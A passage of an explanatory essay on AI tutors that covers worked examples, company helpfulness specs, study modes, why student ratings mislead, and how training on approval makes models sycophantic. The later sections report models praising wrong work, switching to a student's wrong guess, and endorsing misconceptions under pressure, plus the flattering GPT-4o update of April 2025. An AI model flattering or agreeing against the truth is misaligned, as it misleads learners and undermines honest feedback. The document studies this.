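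As she becomes more skilled, the advantage shrinks and can turn into a disadvantage, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. After she has solved five area problems, a sixth worked solution mostly covers what she already knows, and she would do better to spend the time solving one herself. By then, her chance of finding the step in the made-up calculation above has passed 50%.

It isn't clear how sharply a tutor should change the help it gives as students advance. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* compares worked examples, examples with mistakes for students to find and fix, problems with tutoring, and problems without help. The worked examples took the least time and mental effort. But the researchers were surprised to find no sign that some materials suited beginners and others suited more advanced students. In three other studies, students learned more efficiently when worked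 examples were added to practice with a computer tutor than with the tutor alone. Those researchers concluded that a moderate amount of help probably works better than a lot or a little.

GPT Base gave out full solutions freely and did harm, even though full solutions can be very useful. One reason may be that the students had just seen a teacher go through the topic, so many were past the stage where another solution helps most. The more likely reason is how they used the solutions. Students in a worked-example experiment study a solution and then try a similar problem, but the students in Turkey got solutions to problems that counted towards their grades, so they could copy each one and go on to the next problem.

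A tutor can avoid that by solving a different problem. It could show the fifteen-year-old a problem about a garden with an area of 54 square metres and a length 3 metres more than its width. If the width is w, the equation is w(w + 3) = 54, or w² + 3w − 54 = 0, which factors into (w − 6)(w + 9) = 0, so the garden is 6 metres by 9. She then has a full example to follow, and the tutor could ask her to solve the problem she will hand in herself.

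"Never give the answer" is therefore also a proxy, in this case for the student doing the thinking. Following it can mean withholding a solution that a beginner needs, and a tutor can follow it while leaving her stuck or asking only trivial questions. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues use a definition of scaffolding that is closer to the real goal, in which the tutor controls parts of the problem so that the student can reach the solution herself and solve similar problems afterwards. Checking whether the tutor's message contains the answer, such as "5", doesn't measure whether the tutor achieved this.

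How a tutor follows up an answer also matters. When Pal Chowdhury and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as a tutor on 30 problems with a simulated student, they found five cases where it gave the right answer without checking whether the student agreed. A rule could allow the tutor to give the answer but require it to check. England's Department for Education already allows the full solution only after a genuine attempt, which the fifteen-year-old has made. Under the department's rule, she could have the solution after a hint or two, whereas GPT Tutor's instructions would have kept it from her all evening.

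### How OpenAI and Anthropic write helpfulness down

General-purpose assistants have no teaching rule of this kind by default, and their makers describe helpfulness more broadly. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) calls the assistant a tool for empowering users and developers and aims to maximise users' freedom to use it as they see fit. To avoid being "paternalistic", the company prefers to write as many rules as it can as guidelines, the weakest level of instruction, which users can override implicitly through context.

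OpenAI illustrates the need for defaults with a user who asks for code and might want a detailed explanation or just code that runs. The model can't tell which from the request alone. Homework requests are ambiguous in the same way. If the fifteen-year-old mentions tomorrow's test, the model has a reason to explain more and solve less, because OpenAI wants it to respect the intent behind an instruction as well as the wording. If she doesn't mention the test, the spec's emphasis on her autonomy favours giving her what she asked for.

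OpenAI has revised the document several times, most recently in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a section from October 2025 that discourages behaviour likely to contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI placed the section at the root level, where neither users nor developers can override it. Its examples concern emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. As OpenAI summarises it, the section doesn't address academic reliance, such as a student being unable to factor an equation without ChatGPT.

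In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). These principles apply to the fifteen-year-old. In its summary of them, OpenAI lists dangers such as self-harm, sexualised or violent role-play and substance misuse, but doesn't include homework.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude comes closer to separating the three kinds of helpfulness. The company wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to attend to the goals behind them, and to care about the person's long-term wellbeing while respecting their right to make their own decisions. Its test for acceptable reliance on Claude is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, which is fine, but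 someone who has said they want to improve their skills should get a different kind of help.

Anthropic's test is whether users would, on reflection, endorse relying on Claude. This is sensible for adults with a clear purpose but harder to apply to a tired teenager. She might be glad to copy a solution at eleven at night, then wish during an exam the next morning that the tutor had refused. She might also be happy to rely on Claude for history dates indefinitely. Anthropic leaves Claude to judge, often from a few lines of text, what she would endorse on reflection.

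### Study modes and the off switch

The companies have also built separate modes for students. When a student turns one on, the model has less to infer about what the student wants. OpenAI built study mode. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025 and opened it to other Claude users that August, when Google also added Guided Learning to Gemini. All three modes lead the student through a problem in stages, with questions and explanations, and all were optional at launch.

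On 18 August 2026, OpenAI began placing users in a separate version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. If a teenager seems to be trying to shortcut an assignment, a reminder can redirect them to study mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set Study Hours, during which study mode is on by default.

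*ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that, outside those hours, the teen version still starts in ordinary chat but nudges users towards study mode. OpenAI told Bonifacic of gains in trials but gave no figures, so the claim is impossible to assess.

Many of the features that matter most for teaching require a parent to link their account to the child's and switch them on or off, according to Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*. The child must accept the invitation to link. When OpenAI decides that the user is an adult, the link and the parent's settings both end. A user who thinks they were given the teen version by mistake can verify their age to have its protections removed, as MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) explains. An eighteen-year-old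 first-year student therefore has only her own resolve to rely on.

Whether students keep study modes on matters as much as how well the modes teach, but there is very little public evidence about it, and the companies hold the logs. One useful figure would be the share of students who leave study mode within a minute or two of its first guiding question. An experiment would be more useful. A company could start half its student users in study mode and half in ordinary chat, then compare how many in each group were using study mode after a month and how well each group solved problems without help.

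The trials so far offer only indirect clues about how many students would choose a tutor that withholds answers. Shen and Tamkin found in their first pilot that telling people not to use AI doesn't stop everyone. In the supervised Turkish classrooms, students using GPT Tutor could not open a second tab and ask a different chatbot, as students at home can. That experiment therefore only shows what happens when students have to use such a tutor.

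### Competing with an assistant that answers

A company that sells a tutor to students competes with every general assistant that will simply solve the problem. In its Model Spec, OpenAI gives developers wide latitude over their products, trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be "less competitive in an open market". That is a reasonable safeguard against a shopping assistant that refuses to discuss prices, but a tutor's refusal to solve the problem may be what helps the student learn.

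Guiding questions are meant to slow a student down, so a team that designs a tutor around users' preference for fast responses will tend to remove them. OpenAI said it had observed this preference among ChatGPT users, and in January 2026 it responded by shortening the time one of its models spent thinking at two settings. The company was balancing speed against answer quality and wasn't making a decision about tutoring.

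The interests of students and the company can conflict even when most people involved mean well. In the earlier illustrative table, a student has a 60% chance of solving a similar problem alone after a guiding question and a 40% chance after a full answer with the working. Suppose that a student who leaves for another assistant copies a bare answer and has a 30% chance. These numbers are invented. If half the students leave a strict tutor, the company loses half its customers, but the average across all the students is 45%, which is still better than the 40% they would reach if they all stayed with a lenient tutor. The strict tutor is better for students as a group as long as more than a third of them stay.

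If fewer than a third stay, the strict tutor is worse for students too. A developer can have an honest reason for giving more answers, because a student who gets a clear explanation from a tutor may be better off than one who copies from somewhere else. But the argument is convenient for a company that is paid by the subscriber, so it needs to be backed by figures on how many students leave and what they do next.

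Competition works differently when the student isn't the buyer. A school may pay for a tutor because it holds back answers, and a parent may set Study Hours for the same reason. A tutor that gives in too easily then risks losing the sale, although the student can still open another assistant on her phone. A student can also choose this restriction for herself. If she sets Study Hours on Sunday for the rest of the week, she is deciding in advance for Thursday night, when she will be tired and would otherwise ask for the answers to her algebra homework.

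## What students' ratings measure

A student may set Study Hours on Sunday, give her tutor a thumbs-down on Thursday night for asking another question, and then be glad during Friday's test that it asked. A company that asks for a rating at the end of each session records only her opinion from Thursday night.

There is still a good case for making ratings a tutor's objective. Students know things about their own needs that nobody else does, such as which line of an explanation confused them and how much time they have left. A rating takes one click and is available in seconds, whereas a delayed test takes a week. Students also stop using a tutor they dislike, so it can't teach them much.

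The case depends mainly on whether students can tell how much they are learning. Most of the evidence comes from universities, which have asked students to rate their teachers for decades.

### The Harvard physics experiment

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested this with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly split the students in each course between two rooms for two consecutive classes. In the first class, on forces in balance, one room had an active lesson and the other a lecture. In the second, on fluids, the rooms swapped, so every student had both kinds of lesson.

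The lecture and the active lesson used the same slides, handouts and worked solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved the example problems while students filled in the answers. In the active lesson, students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor gave them the same solution. After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The instructors hadn't seen the test, and its author hadn't seen the teaching materials.

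Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active lesson than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, a typical student from the active lesson would outscore about 68% of the lecture students, but would rate her own learning lower than about 71% of them rated theirs. Students also said they would rather have all their physics classes taught as lectures, so a university that chose between the two lessons by survey would have picked the lecture, even though students learned less from it.

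The test came straight after the class, so it doesn't show who remembered more a month later. Both lessons were also less mixed than the students' normal classes, which combined lecturing with occasional quizzes.

A similar gap in opinion appears in ordinary courses. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it, though the classes may also have differed in other ways. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomly assigned tutorial groups to analyse either data from an experiment they had just taken part in or a ready-made set. Students who analysed data from their own experiment had more knowledge and confidence but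 did not give better evaluations. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire, so a modest difference in evaluations could easily have gone undetected.

### Why a smooth explanation feels like understanding

People often judge how well they have learned something by how easy it was to follow, an error called the fluency illusion. Deslauriers and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke smoothly or avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Those who saw the awkward lecturer thought they had retained less, but both groups recalled the same amount.

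The fifteen-year-old could have the same experience with the garden problem. If a tutor writes out w(w + 3) = 40 and every step down to w = 5, she can agree with each line. But it is easier to agree that an equation is right than to write it from a description of a garden, which is what she will have to do on tomorrow's test. If she struggles with a guiding question instead, she is painfully aware of what she doesn't know, even while she is learning it.

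Interviews with 17 of the Harvard students support this explanation. Fifteen found the active lessons more disjointed than the lectures, and 14 described frustration or confusion. Ten worried that nobody would correct the mistakes they made in class. All but one found the lectures more enjoyable and easier to follow.

Students who thought the instructor was effective also felt they had learned more, by about half a standard deviation. Once Deslauriers and colleagues controlled for this opinion, the type of lesson no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. In further interviews, students took "effective" to mean clear, well organised and smooth. A student who calls a tutor effective may therefore be describing its delivery. The link between the two ratings is less conclusive than it looks, though, because both came from the same short survey, and a student in a good mood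 may mark everything higher.

Students who already knew more physics judged their own learning more accurately. This is a problem for using ratings to adjust a tutor, because the students who most need one are probably the worst at judging what they learned from it. Chatbots may make the problem worse, because a lecturer usually becomes less fluent when the material gets hard, while a language model can explain almost anything just as fluently, including things it has got wrong.

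### Popular professors and later courses

A single test after a class can't show whether ratings predict lasting learning. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) could follow students for longer because the US Air Force Academy assigns students to professors at random and requires a fixed set of later courses. Even history majors who had a poor calculus professor must take more mathematics, physics and engineering.

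Carrell and West used data on 10,534 students from 2000 to 2007. Everyone taking introductory calculus had the same syllabus and exams. Each professor marked one question for all the students, so a lenient professor couldn't give her own students an advantage. Carrell and West estimated how much each professor raised students' marks in introductory calculus and in the later courses that depend on it.

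They then ranked the professors on each estimate and on the ratings students gave for "effectiveness in facilitating my learning". A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match perfectly, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with results in calculus and −0.31 with results in later courses. The professor whose students did worst later had the sixth-best ratings. The survey also asked students how much they had learned, and professors who scored higher on that question tended to have students who did worse later.

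Professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught closely to it, which would please students and raise their marks without preparing them for engineering. Less experienced professors got better results in calculus and worse ones later, which fits this account. Carrell and West also raise the possibility that students with a disappointing calculus grade worked harder afterwards to make up for it. In that case the unpopular professors would deserve less credit for their students' later results.

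A professor who was one standard deviation better on either measure raised students' marks by only about 0.05 standard deviations. The negative link with later results is strongest for calculus. In the abstract of an earlier version that covered all subjects, Carrell and West call ratings only "poor predictors" of later achievement. These findings don't show that a university should hire the professors students dislike.

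Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found a similar pattern in *Evaluating students’ evaluations of professors*, a study of students who entered Bocconi University in Milan in 1998. The university randomly assigned them to a class for each compulsory course, and classes in the same course shared a syllabus and exam questions. Teachers whose students did better in later courses received worse ratings, while teachers whose students got high grades in the current exam received better ones. Unlike the professors at the Air Force Academy, teachers at Bocconi usually marked their own students' papers, so generous marking could explain some of the link between ratings and current grades.

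Braga and colleagues suggest that students rate the experience they have just had, which improves with good grades and worsens with hard work. Students of a demanding teacher do the hard work now but benefit from it next year. The work is harder for weaker students, so they should give demanding teachers the lowest ratings. In line with this, ratings matched teachers' effectiveness better in classes with more high-scoring students. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although that day's weather couldn't have changed the term's teaching they were rating.

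How much these misjudgements harm students is uncertain. In their July 2011 draft, Braga and colleagues put the average gap in later grades between the best and worst teacher at 23% of a standard deviation, worth about 14 euros a month in starting salary. In another version from the same year, they put the grade gap at about 43%.

### The dispute over older studies

Defenders of student evaluations have long relied on a different kind of study, in which researchers take a course whose sections have different teachers but the same exam, and check whether the highly rated sections score higher. In 1981, Peter Cohen combined such studies and reported a correlation of about 0.43 between overall ratings and learning. Even at face value, that would mean ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in exam results between sections.

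Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) re-examined these studies in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* and concluded that ratings and learning are unrelated. According to Campus Morning Mail's *It’s the learning not the liking that matters*, they attributed the earlier correlations to small studies and publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results. Large studies showed little or no correlation.

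Small studies can mislead even if every researcher is honest. Suppose ratings have nothing to do with learning, and many researchers each compare ten sections. By chance, about one study in 20 will find a correlation stronger than 0.63 in either direction, the usual threshold for statistical significance in a study of that size. If journals print mostly the positive correlations, readers will see a strong relationship that doesn't exist. In a study of 100 sections, the threshold is only about 0.2, so significant correlations that arise by chance are usually much weaker.

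Some of the defenders' replies are persuasive. When sections share a syllabus and an exam, students may learn similar amounts, leaving little difference for ratings to detect. Herbert Marsh, a psychologist who defended evaluations for decades, argued that teaching has several dimensions, such as organisation, enthusiasm and workload, and that a single overall score hides them. Meta-analyses can also go wrong. Inside Higher Ed reported the new one alongside a Stanford warning that many are misleading, though that warning also applies to the older meta-analyses.

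Defenders of ratings can also point to the Air Force Academy, where ratings correlated positively with current results under random assignment and common marking. Students there could apparently tell who prepared them well for the exam, which is useful information for a family whose child has an exam soon. But this doesn't make ratings a good objective for learning. Training a tutor to raise ratings would work only if later learning rose with them, and the two randomised university studies found the opposite or no useful link.

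### Ratings of AI tutors

Researchers have had much less time to compare students' ratings of AI tutors with what the students learn. *On the Helpfulness of a Zero-Shot Socratic Tutor* (Gold and Geng, 2024) made this comparison in an introductory data science course with 127 students at Boston University. The tutor used GPT-4 and had the homework and its solutions. Gold and Geng instructed it to answer each query with a single question that led the student in the right direction.

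Halfway through the course, students rated how much each source of help had helped them learn. Gold and Geng later compared students with similar programming experience to estimate how using each source affected scores on midterm exams, which students took on paper without AI.

| Source of help | Average rating (1 to 5) | Estimated effect on midterm scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human teaching assistants | 4.2 | +0.7% |
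| AI tutor | 4.0 | −6.3% (light use) to −13.4% (heavy use) |
| ChatGPT | 3.6 | +4.3% |
| Textbook | 2.9 | −8.3% |

Gold and Geng doubt the estimates in the right-hand column, which imply that the textbook harms students and that ChatGPT beats a human assistant. Their reason is that students chose their own help, and those who were struggling probably sought more of it. They also matched students' grades to how the students said they used the tutor, not to their ratings of it. "Heavy use" meant usually asking for a walkthrough of the whole problem. The study therefore shows a popular tutor without a clear learning gain, but it can't show that students who liked the tutor more learned less.

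In a second survey near the end of the course, 91% of the tutor's users called it very or moderately helpful. Only 24% thought it had improved their midterm performance, and 65% thought it had made no difference. Many students evidently called the tutor helpful without believing it had improved their midterm performance. They may have meant that it helped them finish the homework.

Giving away answers may have helped the tutor's ratings. In a sample of 347 homework problems that students discussed with it, the tutor revealed the main idea in 19% and the complete answer in another 12%. Gold and Geng don't think this explains its popularity, since the tutor gave away little in most conversations and students rated human assistants even higher. But nearly a third of conversations is a lot, and the logs were anonymous, so nobody could check whether the students who got answers were the ones who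 gave high ratings.

Students in Munich who used either kind of AI understood no more than those who used none, but the Technical University of Munich reports that they associated unrestricted ChatGPT with ease and helpfulness. The Turkish students who rated their practice with GPT Tutor as more useful also did no better in the exam. These ratings were probably accurate about how the practice felt, but they would have misled anyone who used them to choose a tutor for exam results.

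### When ratings and learning agree

In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) used a design much like the Harvard one with 146 second-year medical students. In the active session, teams had a minute or two to discuss each multiple-choice question about a patient before the instructor explained the answer. Students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the test than after a lecture and, unlike the Harvard students, also felt they had learned more, by 0.56 standard deviations.

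Students have little time to get badly stuck in a minute or two, so these sessions may have felt smoother than the Harvard ones. The medical students had also done team-based learning the year before. Either could explain why they enjoyed the active session, though the experiment didn't test this.

The agreement held only on average. When Boedeker and colleagues split the students by first-year grades, they found that the active session raised test scores in the lower half by about 0.48 standard deviations. In the upper half, the estimated gain was only 0.05, which could easily be due to chance, yet those students' feeling of having learned still rose by 0.48. Someone using a survey would have chosen the better session for the class as a whole, but would not have seen that half the class gained little or nothing from it.

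Feedback on their own work probably also helps people judge how much they have learned. The programmers who learned Trio without AI judged their learning fairly well, perhaps because they had just spent half an hour finding out which errors they could fix. Deslauriers and colleagues recommend giving students an early exam so that they can see what they have actually learned.

A tutor could apply this by asking for the rating later. The fifteen-year-old could first try a new area problem with the tutor switched off, then rate how useful the session was. A developer could test this by randomly assigning students to rate the session before or after the solo problem, then checking which ratings better predict scores on a quiz the following week.

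### Missing ratings and disliked tutors

Ratings are easy to collect partly because they come only from people who choose to give them. At Boston University, 50 of the 127 students answered the first survey, and 34 of those had used the AI tutor. The tutor's score of 4.0 therefore comes from about a quarter of the class.

Students who give up on a tutor are especially likely to be missing from its ratings. In an invented example, 100 students try a tutor. Forty would rate it 2 out of 5 but leave before the survey, and the other 60 stay and rate it 4.5. The company sees an average of 4.5, but the average for all 100 students would be 3.5. A change that drives away the unhappiest students can therefore raise the score. This problem was smaller at Bocconi, where the number of questionnaires was about 80% of enrolment.

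It is reasonable to worry that students will abandon a tutor they dislike. Teachers abandon unpopular methods too. Deslauriers and colleagues cite a survey in which a third of instructors who tried active teaching eventually went back to lecturing, many because students complained. But a company can count how many students leave, so it doesn't need to infer this from ratings, let alone train the tutor to earn good ones.

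It can also try to change what students expect. In a later physics course at Harvard, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining why active lessons feel worse than they are, citing the experiment's results. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said they felt better about the effectiveness of active learning, and 75% said the talk had helped. The course had no comparison group without the talk, so students might have changed their minds anyway. A tutor could tell the fifteen-year-old much the same thing in two sentences before its first guiding question.

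### What a rating can be used for

Students are in a good position to report faults. They know when the tutor was rude, used a word they didn't know, displayed a formula as gibberish, or marked a right answer wrong. A developer can check most of these complaints against the conversation. One well-founded report of a wrong answer is worth acting on even if the average rating is 4.8 out of 5.

Specific questions make faults easier to find. Gold and Geng asked students to rate the tutor separately for ten uses. Nobody who had asked it about Python syntax called it unhelpful, but 10 of the 19 students who had asked it for a midterm study guide did, because the tutor had no information about what the exam would cover. An overall score would have hidden this problem. The simple fix is to give the tutor the exam topics or have it say that it doesn't know them.

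Written comments can do a similar job. The Learning Scientists' *Teaching Effectiveness vs. Teaching Evaluations* suggests that lecturers use last semester's comments to improve the course. Deslauriers and colleagues recommend collecting comments throughout the course, using exercises such as the "one-minute paper", a brief written response from each student. A tutor could ask which step was unclear while there is still time to explain it again.

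A follow-up question also helps developers interpret a thumbs-down, which can mean opposite things. When the tutor asks what the area would be if the garden were 18.5 metres by 21.5, one student may give a thumbs-down because she doesn't know what "area" means here, and another because she wanted the tutor to give her the answer. The tutor should explain the word to the first student. It may already be doing the right thing for the second, so the developer should check how she does on the next problem before changing anything.

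## Praise and agreement: how training on approval makes a tutor flatter

A developer who looks into a thumbs-down can tell whether the student was confused or annoyed, but training a tutor directly on ratings skips that step. If students give slightly more thumbs-ups to replies that praise their work than to replies that correct it, training makes praise more likely, even for work that is wrong. Researchers call the result sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users to please them rather than telling them what is true or useful.

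### From a slight preference to a constant habit

Suppose raters see two replies to the fifteen-year-old's mistaken equation, w + (w + 3) = 40. One praises the equation, and the other asks a question that exposes the mistake. The raters choose the praise 60% of the time.

Developers often convert such choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one reply to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give the chance of choosing a reply as e raised to its reward, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the two rewards. The gap is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one reply over the other. Here the reward for the praise is higher than the reward for the question by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

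Training then looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model could move towards odd replies that the reward model misjudges. The penalty is a weight multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its replies have moved from where they began. This problem has an exact solution, and for two replies it is simple:

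new odds of praise = old odds of praise × e^(reward advantage ÷ penalty weight)

If the weight is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of praise by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The table shows how often the trained model would praise the wrong equation, for different weights and rates of praise before training.

| Praise before training | Weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
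| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

A model that starts at 50% and trains with a weight of 1 ends up praising 60% of the time, as often as raters chose the praise. With a weight of 0.1, the 40% of choices that went to the question have almost no influence on the result. Preference training can also make a tutor more honest. If raters chose the question 60% of the time, training with a weight of 0.1 would take a model from praising 20% of the time to less than half a percent.

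This calculation assumes that raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, that the reward model learns the gap of 0.41 exactly, and that training reaches the best possible model. Real training only approximates these conditions. The weight of 0.1 is illustrative, and its effect depends on the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the weight. The example also leaves out other rewards, such as a separate reward for correct answers, which could cancel out the advantage of 0.41.

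The effect also depends on the starting model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that if a model has no chance of giving a reply before this kind of training, it still has none afterwards. If a model would praise the wrong equation once in 10,000 attempts, multiplying the odds by 58 raises that only to about 0.6%. A model that already corrects the mistake almost every time is therefore much harder to train to flatter.

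Rafailov and colleagues proposed a training method that doesn't use a separate reward model. But it is designed to reach the same solution as training with one, so it doesn't remove the problem of flattery.

### Why the reward can favour agreement

A real model can agree with a student or correct her in thousands of ways. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out that, in this more general case, training increases agreement with a false belief when agreeing replies are over-represented among the replies that earn the most reward.

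Training can make a tutor agree more often even when agreeing has a lower average reward than asking the guiding question, so comparing averages can mislead a developer. Suppose the question gets a reward of 0 and the model has ten equally likely ways to agree with the student. Nine are pleasant and get 0.41 each. The tenth is so absurd that raters prefer it to the question only 1% of the time, which gives it a reward of about −4.6. The average reward for agreeing is then −0.09, but training can drop the tenth reply and keep the other nine. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 52.

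Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by taking factual questions and adding a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They also tried generating several replies to each question and keeping the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies increased, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher on average and less common on the rest. Although the reward models scored corrections higher on most questions, a tutor that gave in on a third of mistakes would still be a poor one.

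Raters may favour agreement because it seems more supportive, or because they share the false belief. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the reply. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, students' thumbs-ups are especially likely to reward replies that agree with their mistakes. The fifteen-year-old thinks her equation is correct, so she is unlikely to notice that a reply praising it is wrong, and hers is the only rating the company gets for that conversation.

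Collecting more ratings helps only if raters make different mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, so checking whether they agree won't reveal it. Similarly, students in a class who all confuse area with perimeter could agree in their ratings of a tutor and share the same error.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

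In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' ratings. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

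The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that users' feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

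OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had influenced both the training and the check on it, so the check was unlikely to expose the problem.

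OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The explanation gives no figures and doesn't report removing the changes one at a time, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help with advice that users later regret, but a student who never learns that the tutor praised a wrong equation may stay satisfied for a long time.

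### People return to the version that takes their side

The evidence that people reward flattery is strongest for personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) compared 11 leading models with human judgement on requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts and statements about harmful acts. Averaged over these, the models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

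The average is hard to interpret because the human figure was 39% for the general advice questions and zero for the conflicts. The conflicts are easier to interpret. They came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the community had decided that all of these posters had. Of the models' replies that clearly supported or opposed the poster, 51% supported the poster.

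Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised their actions. Those with the supportive chatbot felt more strongly that they had been right and were less willing to make amends than those with the critical one. The differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale.

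Across the experiments, people also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, people with the flattering chatbot were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Each person saw only one version, so the preference showed up in ordinary ratings, without a side-by-side comparison. A company that trained on those quality ratings, or kept whichever version people said they would return to, would have selected the flattering chatbot.

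The participants were American adults, with an average age of 38, who were discussing personal conflicts rather than lessons. They reported what they intended to do, but the experiments didn't track whether they came back. The experiments also had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as support, so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for praise.

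The effect could be weaker in algebra than in advice about an argument with a friend, because a teacher will mark the garden problem, and a student whose tutor praised the wrong equation may find out within a day. Whether she then blames the tutor, and whether her earlier thumbs-up has already been used in training, will vary by product.

### A student's guess changes the answer

*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested whether a model changes its answer when a student mentions one. It used 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection covering 57 subjects, and five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. Arvin asked each question on its own, and then in versions where the student suggested one answer ("Is it C?") or named two she was considering.

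Every model became more accurate when the student mentioned the right answer and less accurate when she mentioned only wrong ones, so the students who most needed correcting got the worst help. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, changed the most. It got 68% of the questions right when Arvin's prompt mentioned no answer, as much as about 83% when the prompt included the right answer, and as little as about 53% when it included a wrong one.

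Larger models were steadier. The gap between the best and worst wordings was about 8 points for GPT-4o, compared with about 30 for GPT-4.1-nano. But newer models weren't always better. GPT-4.1 switched to an answer the student had mentioned on 6.2% of questions, compared with 4.4% for the older GPT-4o. A school that uses a small model to save money could get a tutor that is easier to sway, and the school wouldn't learn this from a leading model's results.

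Some of this shift could be sensible. Students usually guess better than chance, so an unsure person might treat a classmate's guess as a clue. But a student who asks a tutor to check her answer wants independent information, and she gets much less of it if the tutor has counted her guess as evidence. The shifts could also be far larger than a guess justifies. On one question, GPT-4.1-nano gave the right answer a probability of 64% when the student suggested no answer. When the student suggested a wrong answer, the model gave that answer a probability of 99%.

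The models in Arvin's study had to reply with a single letter. A tutor that works through the problem before responding may notice the mistake, so these results may overstate how often a tutor would agree with a wrong guess. The results also come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and no real students took part.

### Tutors under pressure

Students also push back when a tutor corrects them. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, built a test called EduFrameTrap to see whether tutors then hold to their corrections. They used language models to write and check 360 common misconceptions, 60 in each of six subjects. In each dialogue, a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student objects, and the tutor gives a second reply, which is the only one scored.

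The student begins hesitantly, plainly or confidently, then applies one of three kinds of pressure. She brings up a different context in which her claim might hold, cites an authority such as her notes, or appeals to the tutor's sympathy. These combinations give nine versions of each misconception, for 3,240 dialogues in total. Kasneci and Kasneci set some aside to refine the test and report results for 2,268 dialogues each with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the share of second replies that endorsed the misconception or blurred the correction, with an example of each kind of pressure adapted to the garden problem.

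| Pressure | What the student might write | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different context | You add the sides to get a perimeter, so doesn't that support my equation? | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | My notes say to add the two sides. | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Sympathy | I'm really stressed. Can't you just say it's right? | 18.1% | 8.9% |

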